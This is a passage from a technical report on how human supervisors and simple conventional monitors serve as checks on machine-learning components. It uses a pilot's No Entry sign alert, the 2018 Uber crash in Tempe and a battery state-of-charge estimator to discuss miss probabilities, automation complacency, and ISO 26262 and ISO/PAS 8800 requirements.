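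The miss-probability formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose a pilot who keeps a proper lookout overlooks one No Entry sign in 1,000, regardless of whether the network sees it. If the network misses 2 in 10,000, the pilot and the network both miss the same sign 2 times in 10 million. If the pilot relaxes and overlooks one sign in 10, they both miss it 2 times in 100,000, a hundred times as often.

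That is still 50 times better than the careful pilot without an alert, so some reliance on the alert does not make it harmful. But the failure no longer looks minor, because one missed alert in ten leads into a restricted area. The benefit also depends on the network meeting its limit. If faded signs raise its miss rate to 1 in 100, the relaxed pilot and the network together miss one sign in 1,000, no better than the careful pilot alone. If the pilot also finds faded signs harder to see, the alert makes the aircraft less safe.

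Improving the network would not necessarily solve this, because a more reliable alert gives pilots more reason to rely on it. EASA warns that operators may trust AI systems too much or too little, and human supervision failed in the 2018 Uber self-driving crash in Tempe. Pai's study has no data on whether pilots would behave this way. A team could test this in a flight simulator by letting crews get used to the alert, then silencing it without notice. They could then compare how many signs these crews miss with how many are missed by crews who never had the alert.

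### What aviation guidance asks designers to record

EASA classifies AI systems by the role people have in their operation. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems can act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. The sign alert would be Level 1, automatic braking probably Level 2, and fully autonomous taxiing Level 3. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E, which depend on the consequences of a failure.

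EASA has not yet adopted the detailed specifications for AI that it proposed in November 2025, which are tied to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and includes guidance on human factors. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the proposal was still awaiting EASA's responses. A planned second proposal would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

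Until then, manufacturers can use Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper (March 2024), which has chapters on human factors and managing errors. EASA describes it as usable but not "definitive or detailed guidance". In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 that adds Level 3, including operations where the human user may be absent. EASA took comments on the proposal until August 12.

EASA wrote in its September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that regulators ask applicants to describe the human role before discussing the route to approval, and to explain how they have handled alerts, override and training. Regulators can also ask whether the expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. For the sign alert, a good answer would include the reaction-time budget and evidence that pilots keep looking outside.

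By contrast, stating who has authority does little to show that human oversight can bound a system's failures. Ryan describes an AI system that helps crews compare options, whose maker says that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". That may be true, but a pilot can make the final decision without noticing that the advice is wrong.

The aviation industry is writing its own standard for developing learned components, ED-324/ARP6983. A joint committee of the European standards body EUROCAE and its US-based counterpart, SAE International, has worked on it since 2019. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. The first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's web page for the committee, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, now with a target of December 31, 2026.

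The draft that the committee presented in August 2025 covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Teams must still carry out a hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the result is level A or B. Whether the standard applies can therefore depend on the claim that a pilot will catch errors. Under the 2023 ratings, the standard covers a sign reader that assists a pilot but not one that taxis the aircraft autonomously.

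Human factors are outside the draft's scope. A team has to record the component's performance requirements, operating domain and data, but evidence that pilots will keep watching has to come from elsewhere. EUROCAE is preparing a separate report on human factors, ER-43, which is also a draft and has the same target date.

Two recent US research reports address the certification of such systems, though neither is binding on manufacturers. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which covers work from 2021 to 2024, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence. In a 2026 report for the Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues develop a safety argument for a system that autonomously aligns an aircraft with the runway, using an approach called Overarching Properties, in which developers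 argue that a system does what its users need, does it correctly and has no unacceptable side effects.

*Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, an Airbus paper by de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, shows one way to record the missing assumption. It applies the draft standard to a hypothetical network that locates an aircraft approaching a tanker to refuel, and includes the severity rating in the requirements by stating that the function's safety effects "shall not be worse than MINOR". A reviewer can then ask for proof that the rest of the system, including its operator, keeps the effects that small. Designers of the sign alert could go further by stating what share of signs pilots must still notice when the alert is silent and citing the simulator trial that measured it.

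## The safety driver as the check: the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

Pai had no data on how pilots behave when the sign alert fails silently, but a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, left a detailed record of one driver in a similar position. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 controlled by an experimental automated driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing the system with a safety driver at the wheel to watch it and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

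### The last six seconds

Streetlights lit the dry road, and the car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 metres per second.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; classified as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar (laser ranging) detects an unknown object; predicted to stay still | Looking down |
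| 4.2 to 2.7 | Label alternates between vehicle and unknown; predicted to stay still or to travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Label changes to bicycle; same two predictions in turn | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Label changes to unknown, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Label changes to bicycle, fully in the car's path; suppresses braking | Looking down |
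| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the driver steers | Starts to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system detected the pedestrian early and tracked her until the impact, but never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path partly from where the object had been, and discarded those earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. After each change, it had no record that she was moving across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to expect them.

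Only part of this was a failure of machine learning. The NTSB mentions machine learning in general terms, and the unstable labels are typical of a learned classifier. But the rule that discarded the earlier positions looks like an ordinary design choice, which a reviewer could have found and questioned.

Uber had also chosen to suppress braking for one second after the system recognised an emergency, because its engineers worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for nothing. During that second, the system would recheck the hazard and look for another path, or the driver would take over, but the system did not alert the driver. If there was still a risk of collision afterwards, the system braked hard only if that would avoid the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, as it did in Tempe.

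Removing the delay would not have been enough. Uber limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. The car therefore needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum allowed braking, but only 1.2 seconds remained.

### The emergency braking that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and bicyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system took control. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons: Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

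The NTSB does not explain how Volvo's software recognised people, so that software may have used machine learning, in which case it was not strictly a conventional check. It was still a separate check that did not rely on Uber's labels. With Volvo's system off, only the driver could keep Uber's software out of the autonomous category of MIL-STD-882E.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes come on 1.4 seconds before. Even with no response from the driver, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

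These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors. The car was also at the edge of the product's operating range, which for pedestrians ended at 43 mph. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a moving dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

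### What the design assumed of the driver

Uber's procedures required drivers to watch the road and the system, hold their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and record unusual events on a tablet. They had to take over in an emergency, but only if a collision was imminent and the system had not misread the scene. This design depended on a person staying this ready through long periods in which nothing went wrong.

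The driver clearly met one of the four requirements for a check, which was to have a safe action available. Braking or steering disengaged the system immediately, and the car could stop in about 22 metres.

The check failed on the first requirement, noticing the error. The driver had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, where it streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down there. On the first lap of the route, she looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet logged no input from her.

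She therefore also failed to act in time, although an attentive driver probably could have. The NTSB notes that drivers rarely look beyond their own lane in a bend, and the car left a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from the point of collision. It subtracts the time needed to stop and calculates that a driver had 1.9 seconds from there to start braking. This understates the time available, because a braking car takes longer to reach the same point. The car needed 22 of the 74 metres to stop and would have taken 2.6 seconds to cover the other 52. A driver who reacted in 3 seconds, the time allowed for the taxiing pilot, would have hit the pedestrian at about 27 mph.

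The last requirement is independence. The driver had a clear view of the pedestrian from 5.6 seconds before impact and did not need Uber's sensors to see her. The driver's attention was less independent of the system, because people watch a machine less closely when it rarely fails. The NTSB calls this automation complacency and cites evidence of it from air traffic control, simulated industrial plants and the grounding of a passenger ship. It sums up the research on monitoring automation for failures by saying that "humans are very poor at this task".

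This driver had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. After so many successes, a team can't rely on a driver's miss probability measured once, on an early and unreliable version of the software.

### Monitoring, staffing and safety management

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's distraction by her phone. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of its drivers and failure to guard against their complacency, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

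Uber already had a camera pointed at each driver, but supervisors rarely watched the video, usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the rest. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's video before the crash.

About five months before the crash, Uber went from two people per car to one. The second person had recorded events on a laptop, and a new tablet made that task simple enough for the driver to do alone. The change allowed Uber to run more cars. But it also removed a second person who could watch the road, gave the driver a reason to look away from it, and left nobody in the car to object if the driver watched a television show.

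The company had no safety division and no formal safety plan, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager. When it resumed tests in December 2018, it had changed much of this:

| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's warning and emergency braking | Off in automated mode | On |
| Uber's own emergency braking | Delayed for a second, and only if it would prevent a collision | Immediate, even if it only softens the impact |
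| Limit on how quickly braking builds up | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Earlier positions of a relabelled object | Discarded | Kept |
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Check on the driver's attention | Infrequent video review | Camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor after several seconds of looking away |
| Longest time at the wheel | 10 hours | 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
| Top speed in tests | 45 mph | 25 mph |
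| Safety management | Head of operations | Separate safety department |

The lower speed probably improves the human check the most. At 25 mph the car can stop in about 7 metres, so a driver who first sees a pedestrian 74 metres ahead has 6 seconds to react instead of 2.6. The chime helps less because a driver can look away for three seconds without setting it off, which could have been too long in Tempe. The NTSB says only that the second person and the new camera begin to address the lack of oversight.

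The crash has also become a standard example in work on human oversight. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, class the driver's role as "trivial monitoring", in which a person can stop the machine but cannot otherwise influence its decisions. They find failures in the machine, the workflow, the interface and the person, and object that the driver was held legally liable but the company was not. They also count fatigue as a factor, which the NTSB ruled out, but their wider argument does not depend on it. The driver broke a clear rule, and Uber had built a system in which one person doing so was enough to remove the last check.

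### How much credit a human response can claim

Engineers in the process industries have relied on people for longer. *Control systems*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives their typical assumption for a well-designed system, which is that an operator responding to an alarm fails to take the correct action 1 time in 10. In the miss-probability formula, such a check reduces harm by a factor of 10 at most. This failure rate is 100 times the 1 in 1,000 that Smith assumed for operators in the MIL-STD-882E examples.

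A plant that claims more risk reduction has to meet stricter rules. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm with a claimed risk reduction of up to 10 counts as a low-integrity function. Above 10, the sensor, alarm, operator and final valve or switch together count as a safety instrumented system, and inspectors apply the process-industry standard for such systems, BS EN 61511. Even a low-integrity function needs more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than an ordinary alarm. The guidance does not specify how reliable an operator is, and it warns that formal methods for estimating human error need expert users.

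Logerot, in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, questions whether engineers who claim the figure of 1 in 10 do enough to ensure the 90 percent success rate it implies. The instrument has to work, the alarm must not have been disabled or suppressed, and the operator has to know what to do. Sometimes two operators must both respond correctly. If each succeeds 90 percent of the time, independently of the other, the pair succeeds only 81 percent of the time.

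Companies disagree about how much risk reduction to credit to alarms. AIChE's *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) describes some that give alarms no credit and others that allow a risk reduction of 100. The automation society ISA (2016) describes a debate over whether better equipment, such as separate sensors and a dedicated alarm panel, justifies a larger claim. It usually does not appear to, because if the equipment fails once in 1,000 demands and the operator once in 10, the combination still fails slightly more than once in 10.

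These figures all assume that the person hears an alarm. The Tempe driver heard one only 0.2 seconds before impact, so the convention does not justify crediting her with a miss probability of 1 in 10. A cautious team would start from a miss probability of 1, as the MIL-STD-882E handbook does for software, and lower it only when it had measurements. At a random moment on this trip, there was about a one in three chance that the driver was looking down and not watching for hazards. Many of those glances were short enough to be harmless, but the proportion is still a poor basis for claiming 1 in 10.

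### Experiments on people who supervise machines

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, measured how often drivers catch silent failures. They put 48 drivers in a moving simulator and exposed each to six failures in which the automated car neither responded to a hazard nor gave a warning. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle. The drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events for which the paper counts outcomes and did nothing in the other 32, a miss rate of 15 percent.

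The miss rate could well be higher in normal use. The drivers had practised on one silent failure and then faced six more in a single drive, so they had good reason to stay alert. Three-quarters of them also had a display that showed what the car had detected, where it planned to go, or both.

Wang and colleagues also defined a takeover generously. They counted one as soon as the driver turned the wheel by 10 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way, then skipped the rest of the event as if the driver had avoided the hazard. The average takeover came 1.1 seconds before the collision. The Tempe car would have travelled 22 metres in that time, which is the distance it needed to stop, so a driver who took over later than average would still have hit the pedestrian. Drivers took over 0.6 seconds later at night than by day.

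Safety drivers and people who approve an AI system's advice have different jobs but make related mistakes. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy and the general public made an identification, saw an AI system's recommendation, and could then change their answer. They switched to a wrong recommendation in roughly 4 to 9 percent of cases, depending on the sample. The experiment measured only errors of commission, in which someone acts on bad advice. The Tempe driver received no advice from the system, so her error was one of omission.

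The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. An approval screen that takes one click to accept an answer but requires a written reason to reject it would therefore probably weaken the check.

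### Where human checks do better

Some of this evidence may understate how well people perform at work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and four that did not. In those four, experts did tasks from their own field. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for the bias was much weaker in the studies that found it among experts doing realistic work.

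That is a reasonable objection to applying results from online workers to doctors or pilots. But the survey compares a few very different experiments, so it cannot separate the effect of expertise from that of having a reason to care. The driver in Tempe had three weeks of training and was doing her actual job, but neither was enough to prevent the crash.

Even this driver responded to a clear cue. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. A 3-second response to Volvo's collision warning, 2.5 seconds before impact, would have been too late, although she might have reacted faster in an emergency. In a chemical plant where a tank takes an hour to overfill, a 3-second delay would not matter.

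Separate information also helps if it shows the person what the machine has missed. In the simulator study by Wang and colleagues, some drivers saw boxes drawn around the objects that the car had detected, so a pedestrian without a box revealed the failure. These drivers reported better awareness of the situation than drivers without a display, and drivers with better awareness took over more often. A display of the car's planned path raised trust but did not significantly improve awareness. Designers who choose an interface because users trust it could therefore choose one that does little to help drivers catch the car's failures.

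The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over, so the evidence for this route is indirect. The effect of time was clearer. Drivers took over about a second earlier when the hazard was visible from the start than when something hid it at first.

The safety driver's effectiveness in practice is harder to assess. Uber trained its drivers on a closed course with motorised dummies, and the drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests. Some of them presumably took over in time, but nobody can tell from the fleet's record how many of those pedestrians the system would have avoided by itself. In one earlier incident, a driver took over and avoided an oncoming vehicle, but had a smaller accident by steering into a parked car.

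### What a record of a human check should contain

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failure modes need direct evaluation. A record of a human check can follow the same principle. It needs six entries, which for the Tempe car would have looked roughly like this:

| Entry | What to state | The Tempe car |
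|---|---|---|
| Cue | What shows the person that the function has failed | The view of the road; an alert 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Time | How long the response takes, and how long the person has | 2.6 seconds to react after the bend; the driver had taken 3 seconds to respond to an earlier alert |
| Information source | What the person can see or hear without the function's help | A direct view of the road |
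| Authority | What the person may do, and when | Take over at once, but only if a collision is truly imminent |
| Workload | Other tasks, length of shift, and how often the person has to act | Sole driver, who also recorded events; long periods without action |
| Test | How often people caught the failure under these conditions | A driving test after training; infrequent video review |

A reviewer comparing the entries before the crash could have seen that drivers would have less time to respond than they would plausibly need, and that nobody had measured how attentive drivers stayed.

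For the time entry, AIChE describes a method for alarms that lists each step of the operator's response and then works out the time required. A safety driver would have to look up, recognise the hazard, judge that the system will not brake, and press the pedal. The third step is easy to leave out of the list, and Uber's instruction to intervene only in real emergencies made that step longer.

The test needs the most care, because people who expect a failure are better at catching it. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a simulator study in which the car heads for a motorcycle in every automated trial without alerting the driver. The researchers varied the motorcycle's position so that drivers could not learn where to look, but they could still learn to expect a failure. A trial like the one suggested for the sign alert, with a single unannounced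 failure after hours of faultless driving, would be closer to normal use.

Such a test can be fairly small if the claim is modest. By the same arithmetic as for the warehouse detector, showing a miss probability of at most 1 in 10 takes 29 drivers in a row who catch the failure in time to prevent the collision. Showing a probability of at most 1 in 100 takes 299.

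## A conventional monitor on a battery charge estimator

Unlike the Tempe driver, a voltage sensor does not become less watchful after months without a failure. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), Skoglund, Warg and colleagues at RISE, a Swedish research institute, consider a check of this kind on a neural network that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. They ask how an independent assessor could judge the network's safety if a simple conventional monitor could block its output.

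### From a wrong estimate to an overheated battery

A battery's state of charge is the charge it still holds, as a percentage of its capacity. The car uses this figure to predict its range and to avoid overcharging the battery or draining it too deeply. No sensor measures the state of charge directly, so conventional estimators add up the current flowing in and out, compare the battery's voltage at rest with a known curve, or use a model of its chemistry. Estimation is difficult because a battery's behaviour changes with temperature, age and discharge rate, but a network can learn these patterns from data.

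The direction of an error matters because an estimate that is too low can cause overcharging. Suppose the battery is 95 percent full, the network's estimate is 75 percent, and the car stops charging when the estimate reaches 90. If the error stays the same, the charger adds another 15 points and brings the battery to 110 percent of its capacity. Overcharging heats the cells and breaks down their electrolyte. In extreme cases it leads to thermal runaway, in which the heat speeds up the reactions that produce it.

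Skoglund and colleagues are therefore right to link the worst hazard to underestimation, but they are less consistent about what that hazard is. They identify the most critical consequence as thermal runaway when they describe the monitor, but as gas escaping from the battery into the passenger compartment when they assign failure modes. Overheated cells release gas, so both belong to the same chain of events, but a full hazard analysis would probably list them separately because they harm people in different ways.

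If the estimator overestimates the charge, the car runs out sooner than the driver expects, and the cells may discharge too deeply. The study mentions deep discharge but concentrates on underestimation.

### The monitor pattern and its condition

Engineers call this a safety cage or safety envelope. In the car industry, the idea predates the current interest in neural networks. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of methods for verifying machine learning, describes an early proposal by Heckemann and colleagues for an independent mechanism that continuously monitors the sensor input. If the function is about to leave its valid area, the cage triggers a safe action, such as an emergency stop or a reduced mode of operation.

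In Skoglund and colleagues' version, input signals go to both a complex component and a simple monitor. The complex component calculates an output, and the monitor blocks it if it lies outside a safe range. Most of the time, the car benefits from the complex component's better performance. When that component fails, the monitor keeps the car safe, possibly with lower performance. This arrangement lets designers place the strict safety requirements on the simple monitor, where they can realistically meet them.

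This works only if the monitor can intervene in every failure mode of the complex component. If it can't, some of the safety requirements still apply to the complex component, and its developers have to show that it meets them.

The battery monitor reads voltage and temperature. The study gives no thresholds, but a typical rule might use the cell's charging limit, which is about 4.2 volts for the type of lithium-ion cell in the experiment. If the network estimated 80 percent charge while the cell was above that limit, the estimate would have to be wrong, and the monitor would block it without needing to know the true charge.

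However, blocking an estimate stops the charger only if the battery management system treats a missing estimate as a reason to stop charging. If the system carries on with the last value it received, the monitor has detected the failure without preventing its effects.

### Which failures the monitor covers

The rest of the car uses the estimator like a sensor, so the team started from ISO 26262's list of typical sensor failures and the measures against them. The team assigned each measure to either the monitor or the network, as shown below (the examples are illustrative).

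| Failure mode | Example | Measures assigned to the monitor | Concern that remains with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of range | An estimate of 130 percent | Plausibility check | Response to invalid sensor readings |
| Offset | Always 15 points too low | Comparison of redundant inputs; correlation between sensors; plausibility check | Tests against known answers |
| Stuck within range | Stays at 60 percent during charging | Comparison of redundant inputs | Detection during operation; tests against known answers |
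| Oscillation | Swings between 40 and 70 percent | Correlation between sensors | Detection during operation |

The network's developers still have three tasks. They have to detect abnormal behaviour while the car is in use, such as an estimate that freezes or swings. They also have to test the network on inputs with known correct answers, to reveal constant errors. Finally, they have to verify that out-of-range sensor readings do not make the estimate unreliable.

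Every failure mode appears on both sides of the table, so the monitor does not fully cover any of them. Skoglund and colleagues accept this and claim only that the monitor handles some of the faults. By their own condition, safety still depends partly on the network.

The division depends on what the car is required to do, though. A monitor with two measurements can't enforce a requirement that the estimate be correct. For example, many wrong estimates between 30 and 70 percent would be compatible with an ordinary voltage and temperature. But if the charger only has to avoid overcharging the battery, a voltage limit could probably cover all four rows, because a cell can't be overcharged without its voltage rising, whatever the network's estimate. A team that writes the narrower requirement can rely on the network for much less.

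### Forcing single bits to the wrong value

To examine the network's share, the researchers used fault injection, which means deliberately putting errors into a system to see how it responds. They used an already trained network that Wong, Bosello and colleagues had published in 2021. It receives a voltage, a current and a temperature at each step, and gives one estimate for every 300 steps. They left the network unchanged and corrupted its test data before running it.

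A computer stores each of these readings as 64 bits. In each run, the researchers held one bit of one input at 0 or 1 from the start of a discharge. They did this for bits 3 to 64 of all three inputs, which makes 372 combinations. They left out the first two bits because changing them could produce numbers so large that the program would raise an error before the network gave an estimate. They compared the resulting estimates with those from clean data.

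Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. The size of the error also depended on which bit was faulty. Faults in bits 2 to 12, which hold the exponent and so set the scale of the number, could change the estimate greatly. The remaining bits hold the number's digits, and the effect of faults there shrank quickly from one bit to the next.

A voltage fault that stuck bit 11 at 1 had no visible effect until the charge fell below about 44 percent. The network's inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and by that point the scaled voltage had dropped below one half. Changing bit 11 from 0 to 1 multiplies a reading by 4, so 0.4 becomes 1.6. In a reading of 0.8 the bit is already 1, so the fault changes nothing. A team that tested only a nearly full battery would have missed the fault.

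Forcing bits to 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs, but the errors in the temperature data changed the estimates least. Skoglund and colleagues suggest that the network gives its inputs different weights, which makes its behaviour hard to predict from the size of an input error.

They conclude that it is critical for the monitor to detect such faults in the input data. An even simpler check, a single line of conventional code that rejects off-scale readings before they reach the network, could catch many of them. If a reading is at least 0.25, any exponent bit that changes it by sticking at 1 raises it to between 1 and 2, which is off the scale. Bits stuck at 0 are more dangerous because they can shrink a reading of 0.8 to practically zero, which is still on the scale. For voltage, that would make a nearly full battery look almost empty.

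The published results don't show whether the estimate then falls too. The researchers measured errors by root mean squared error and absolute deviation, which both ignore direction. An estimate 20 points too low therefore counts the same as one 20 points too high, although only the low one leads towards overcharging. The test data also came from discharging, while the hazard arises during charging. The researchers believe that the results are illustrative for charging too, and point out that an estimate that is too low at the end of a discharge is still wrong when charging begins. That is plausible, but a test on charging data would settle it.

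The experiment did not include a stuck sensor, which is a different fault from a stuck bit. When one bit sticks, the rest of the number keeps changing, often in ways that look absurd. A voltage sensor that freezes at 3.7 volts keeps giving the same ordinary reading.

The experiment reveals a weakness in the network and does not show that the network can meet its share of the safety requirements. Skoglund and colleagues did not test the monitor, the other half of the design, against these faults, so the study provides no miss probability for it. They plan to evaluate its effectiveness in future work.

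### Dividing a safety requirement under ISO 26262

Car engineers grade a hazardous event by its severity, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how well the people involved could control it (Ansys, *ISO 26262 Definitions*). The result is an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A, the least strict, to D. Below these is QM (quality management), which requires only the company's ordinary development process. ISO (2018) specifies that QM is not an ASIL.

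A component normally inherits the ASIL of the requirement it has to meet, but the developers of a neural network may be unable to satisfy the higher levels. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) gives this as one reason to use ASIL decomposition, which replaces one requirement with two redundant ones at lower levels. The other reasons are cost and the need to include parts not developed under ISO 26262.

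Under Part 9 of the standard's first edition (ISO, 2011), designers can divide an ASIL D requirement into C and A, B and B, or D and QM. They can divide an ASIL C requirement into B and A, or C and QM. When one of the two parts is a safety mechanism such as a monitor, it should get the higher level, because it is usually smaller and simpler than the function it protects. The second edition, published in 2018, keeps the method.

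The battery study does not assign an ASIL. If a carmaker rated overcharging as ASIL D, it could develop the monitor to ASIL D and the network to QM. This would relax the requirements on the network much more than MIL-STD-882E did for the warehouse cart, where adding a bumper did not change the tasks required for a catastrophic hazard. The comparison is loose because the risk levels of the two standards do not correspond directly.

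Four conditions limit this relief:

- Each of the two requirements must satisfy the original requirement by itself. A monitor that catches only some of the dangerous underestimates does not qualify.
- The elements that meet them must be sufficiently independent. Otherwise both inherit the original ASIL, and the network is back at D.
- The limits on random hardware failures stay the same, and so does the level of the formal reviews, audits and assessments.
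- If switching the element off does not prevent the harm, the designers must show that the independent elements will remain available.

Sources disagree about whether the network still has a safety requirement after such a division. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) treats a learned component as not safety-related once its designers have shown that the monitor is independent and have given the monitor the original level. ISO's text is stricter because it still requires designers to allocate a safety requirement to the main function, even at QM. This difference affects the paperwork considerably, because a network with a safety requirement also comes under the newer rules for AI.

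### What counts as evidence of independence

Designers have to support the claim of independence with a dependent failure analysis. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* summary, this analysis is meant to find single events or causes that could defeat the independence and violate a safety requirement. It covers common cause failures, such as the loss of a shared power supply, and cascading failures, in which one element causes the other to fail. For example, the network's program might take up so much processor time that the monitor runs too late.

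ISO illustrates the difficulty with a system that compares two temperature sensors and switches to a safe state if their readings differ by 5 °C or more. The comparison misses a fault that shifts both readings together, because the difference stays below 5 °C. Duplicating a component does not solve this, and ISO generally does not accept two identical devices or two copies of the same software as grounds for a lower ASIL unless an analysis shows that they are independent or that their common failures lead to a safe state.

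The network was most sensitive to voltage faults, and voltage is one of the two quantities the monitor reads. If a bit sticks in the network's copy of the reading, the monitor still has the correct voltage and can block the estimate. But if the network and the monitor share a voltage sensor and it freezes at 3.7 volts, both get the same wrong reading. Only the temperature can then reveal the overcharging, perhaps after the cells have already been damaged.

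A separate voltage sensor for the monitor, preferably of a different design and with its own wiring and power supply, would remove this cause. The study includes no dependent failure analysis and does not establish whether the monitor has its own sensors. Its diagram of responsibilities is therefore a starting point for an ASIL decomposition, but an assessor would still need evidence to justify the decomposition.

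Deciding how much independence is "sufficient" is largely a matter of judgment. An annex to Part 9 (ISO, 2018) gives a framework for identifying dependent failures, but engineers still find it hard to agree on when the remaining dependence is acceptable. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), teams that want to save effort by testing each redundant channel separately must either verify that the channels are independent or include the dependence in their statistics. Thorough documentation is critical in both cases.

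### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for the learned part

ISO 26262 gives little guidance on training data or networks whose internals nobody can usefully review. ISO (2024) published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 to fill this gap for road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue sooner than a full standard. It covers both AI that performs a vehicle function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism.

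Skoglund and colleagues use the monitor to separate what ISO 26262 covers from what ISO/PAS 8800 covers. The hazard analysis, the monitor and any ordinary code that prepares the sensor data remain under ISO 26262, while the trained network comes under ISO/PAS 8800. Functions with cameras, radar or other complex sensors, unlike the battery estimator, also need ISO 21448, which covers harm caused by limited performance when nothing has broken.

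Work on the network starts from the safety requirements still assigned to it. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the specification recommends deriving detailed requirements from these requirements, a definition of the possible inputs, safety analyses and shortcomings discovered in operation. If the network cannot meet the requirements, its developers go back to the designers of the whole system, who can restrict the operating conditions or add redundancy.

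ISO concluded that it could not set detailed requirements for every case because the uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so fast. It instead asks each project for an assurance argument, in effect a safety case for the AI elements of its vehicle. The relevant chapter covers the argument's context, the categories of evidence, the role of numerical targets and how to evaluate the result, and an annex gives an example structure. An August 2024 draft (ISO, 2024) also included "assurance claim points", places in the argument where a team justifies its confidence in an assumption, a reasoning step or a piece of evidence.

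The battery study stops short of a complete argument, but its contents indicate what one would have to include and how much is missing.

| Claim | What the study offers | What is still needed |
|---|---|---|
| The training data represent real use | Six mixed discharge cycles from one type of cell; good performance at 25 °C | Charging, cold and hot weather, whole battery packs |
| The estimate is not dangerously low | Size of errors under 372 injected faults | Direction of errors; frozen and drifting sensors |
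| The network stays valid as the battery ages | A recommendation to monitor it in service | Data from aged cells; a rule for when to retrain |
| The monitor blocks the remaining dangerous errors | A design | Thresholds, tests and a dependent failure analysis |

The third row matters because a network trained on new cells can become less accurate over the years even if no part of the car breaks. A test before sale therefore cannot establish that the network will still work in an old car.

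Both documents are under revision. In October 2026 ISO registered a project for the first part, on definitions and concepts, of a full ISO 8800 standard. A separate project, listed in DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, began in June and should eventually provide worked examples. Comments on a second working draft of Part 9, which contains the rules on dividing requirements, closed in March, according to ISO's project listing.

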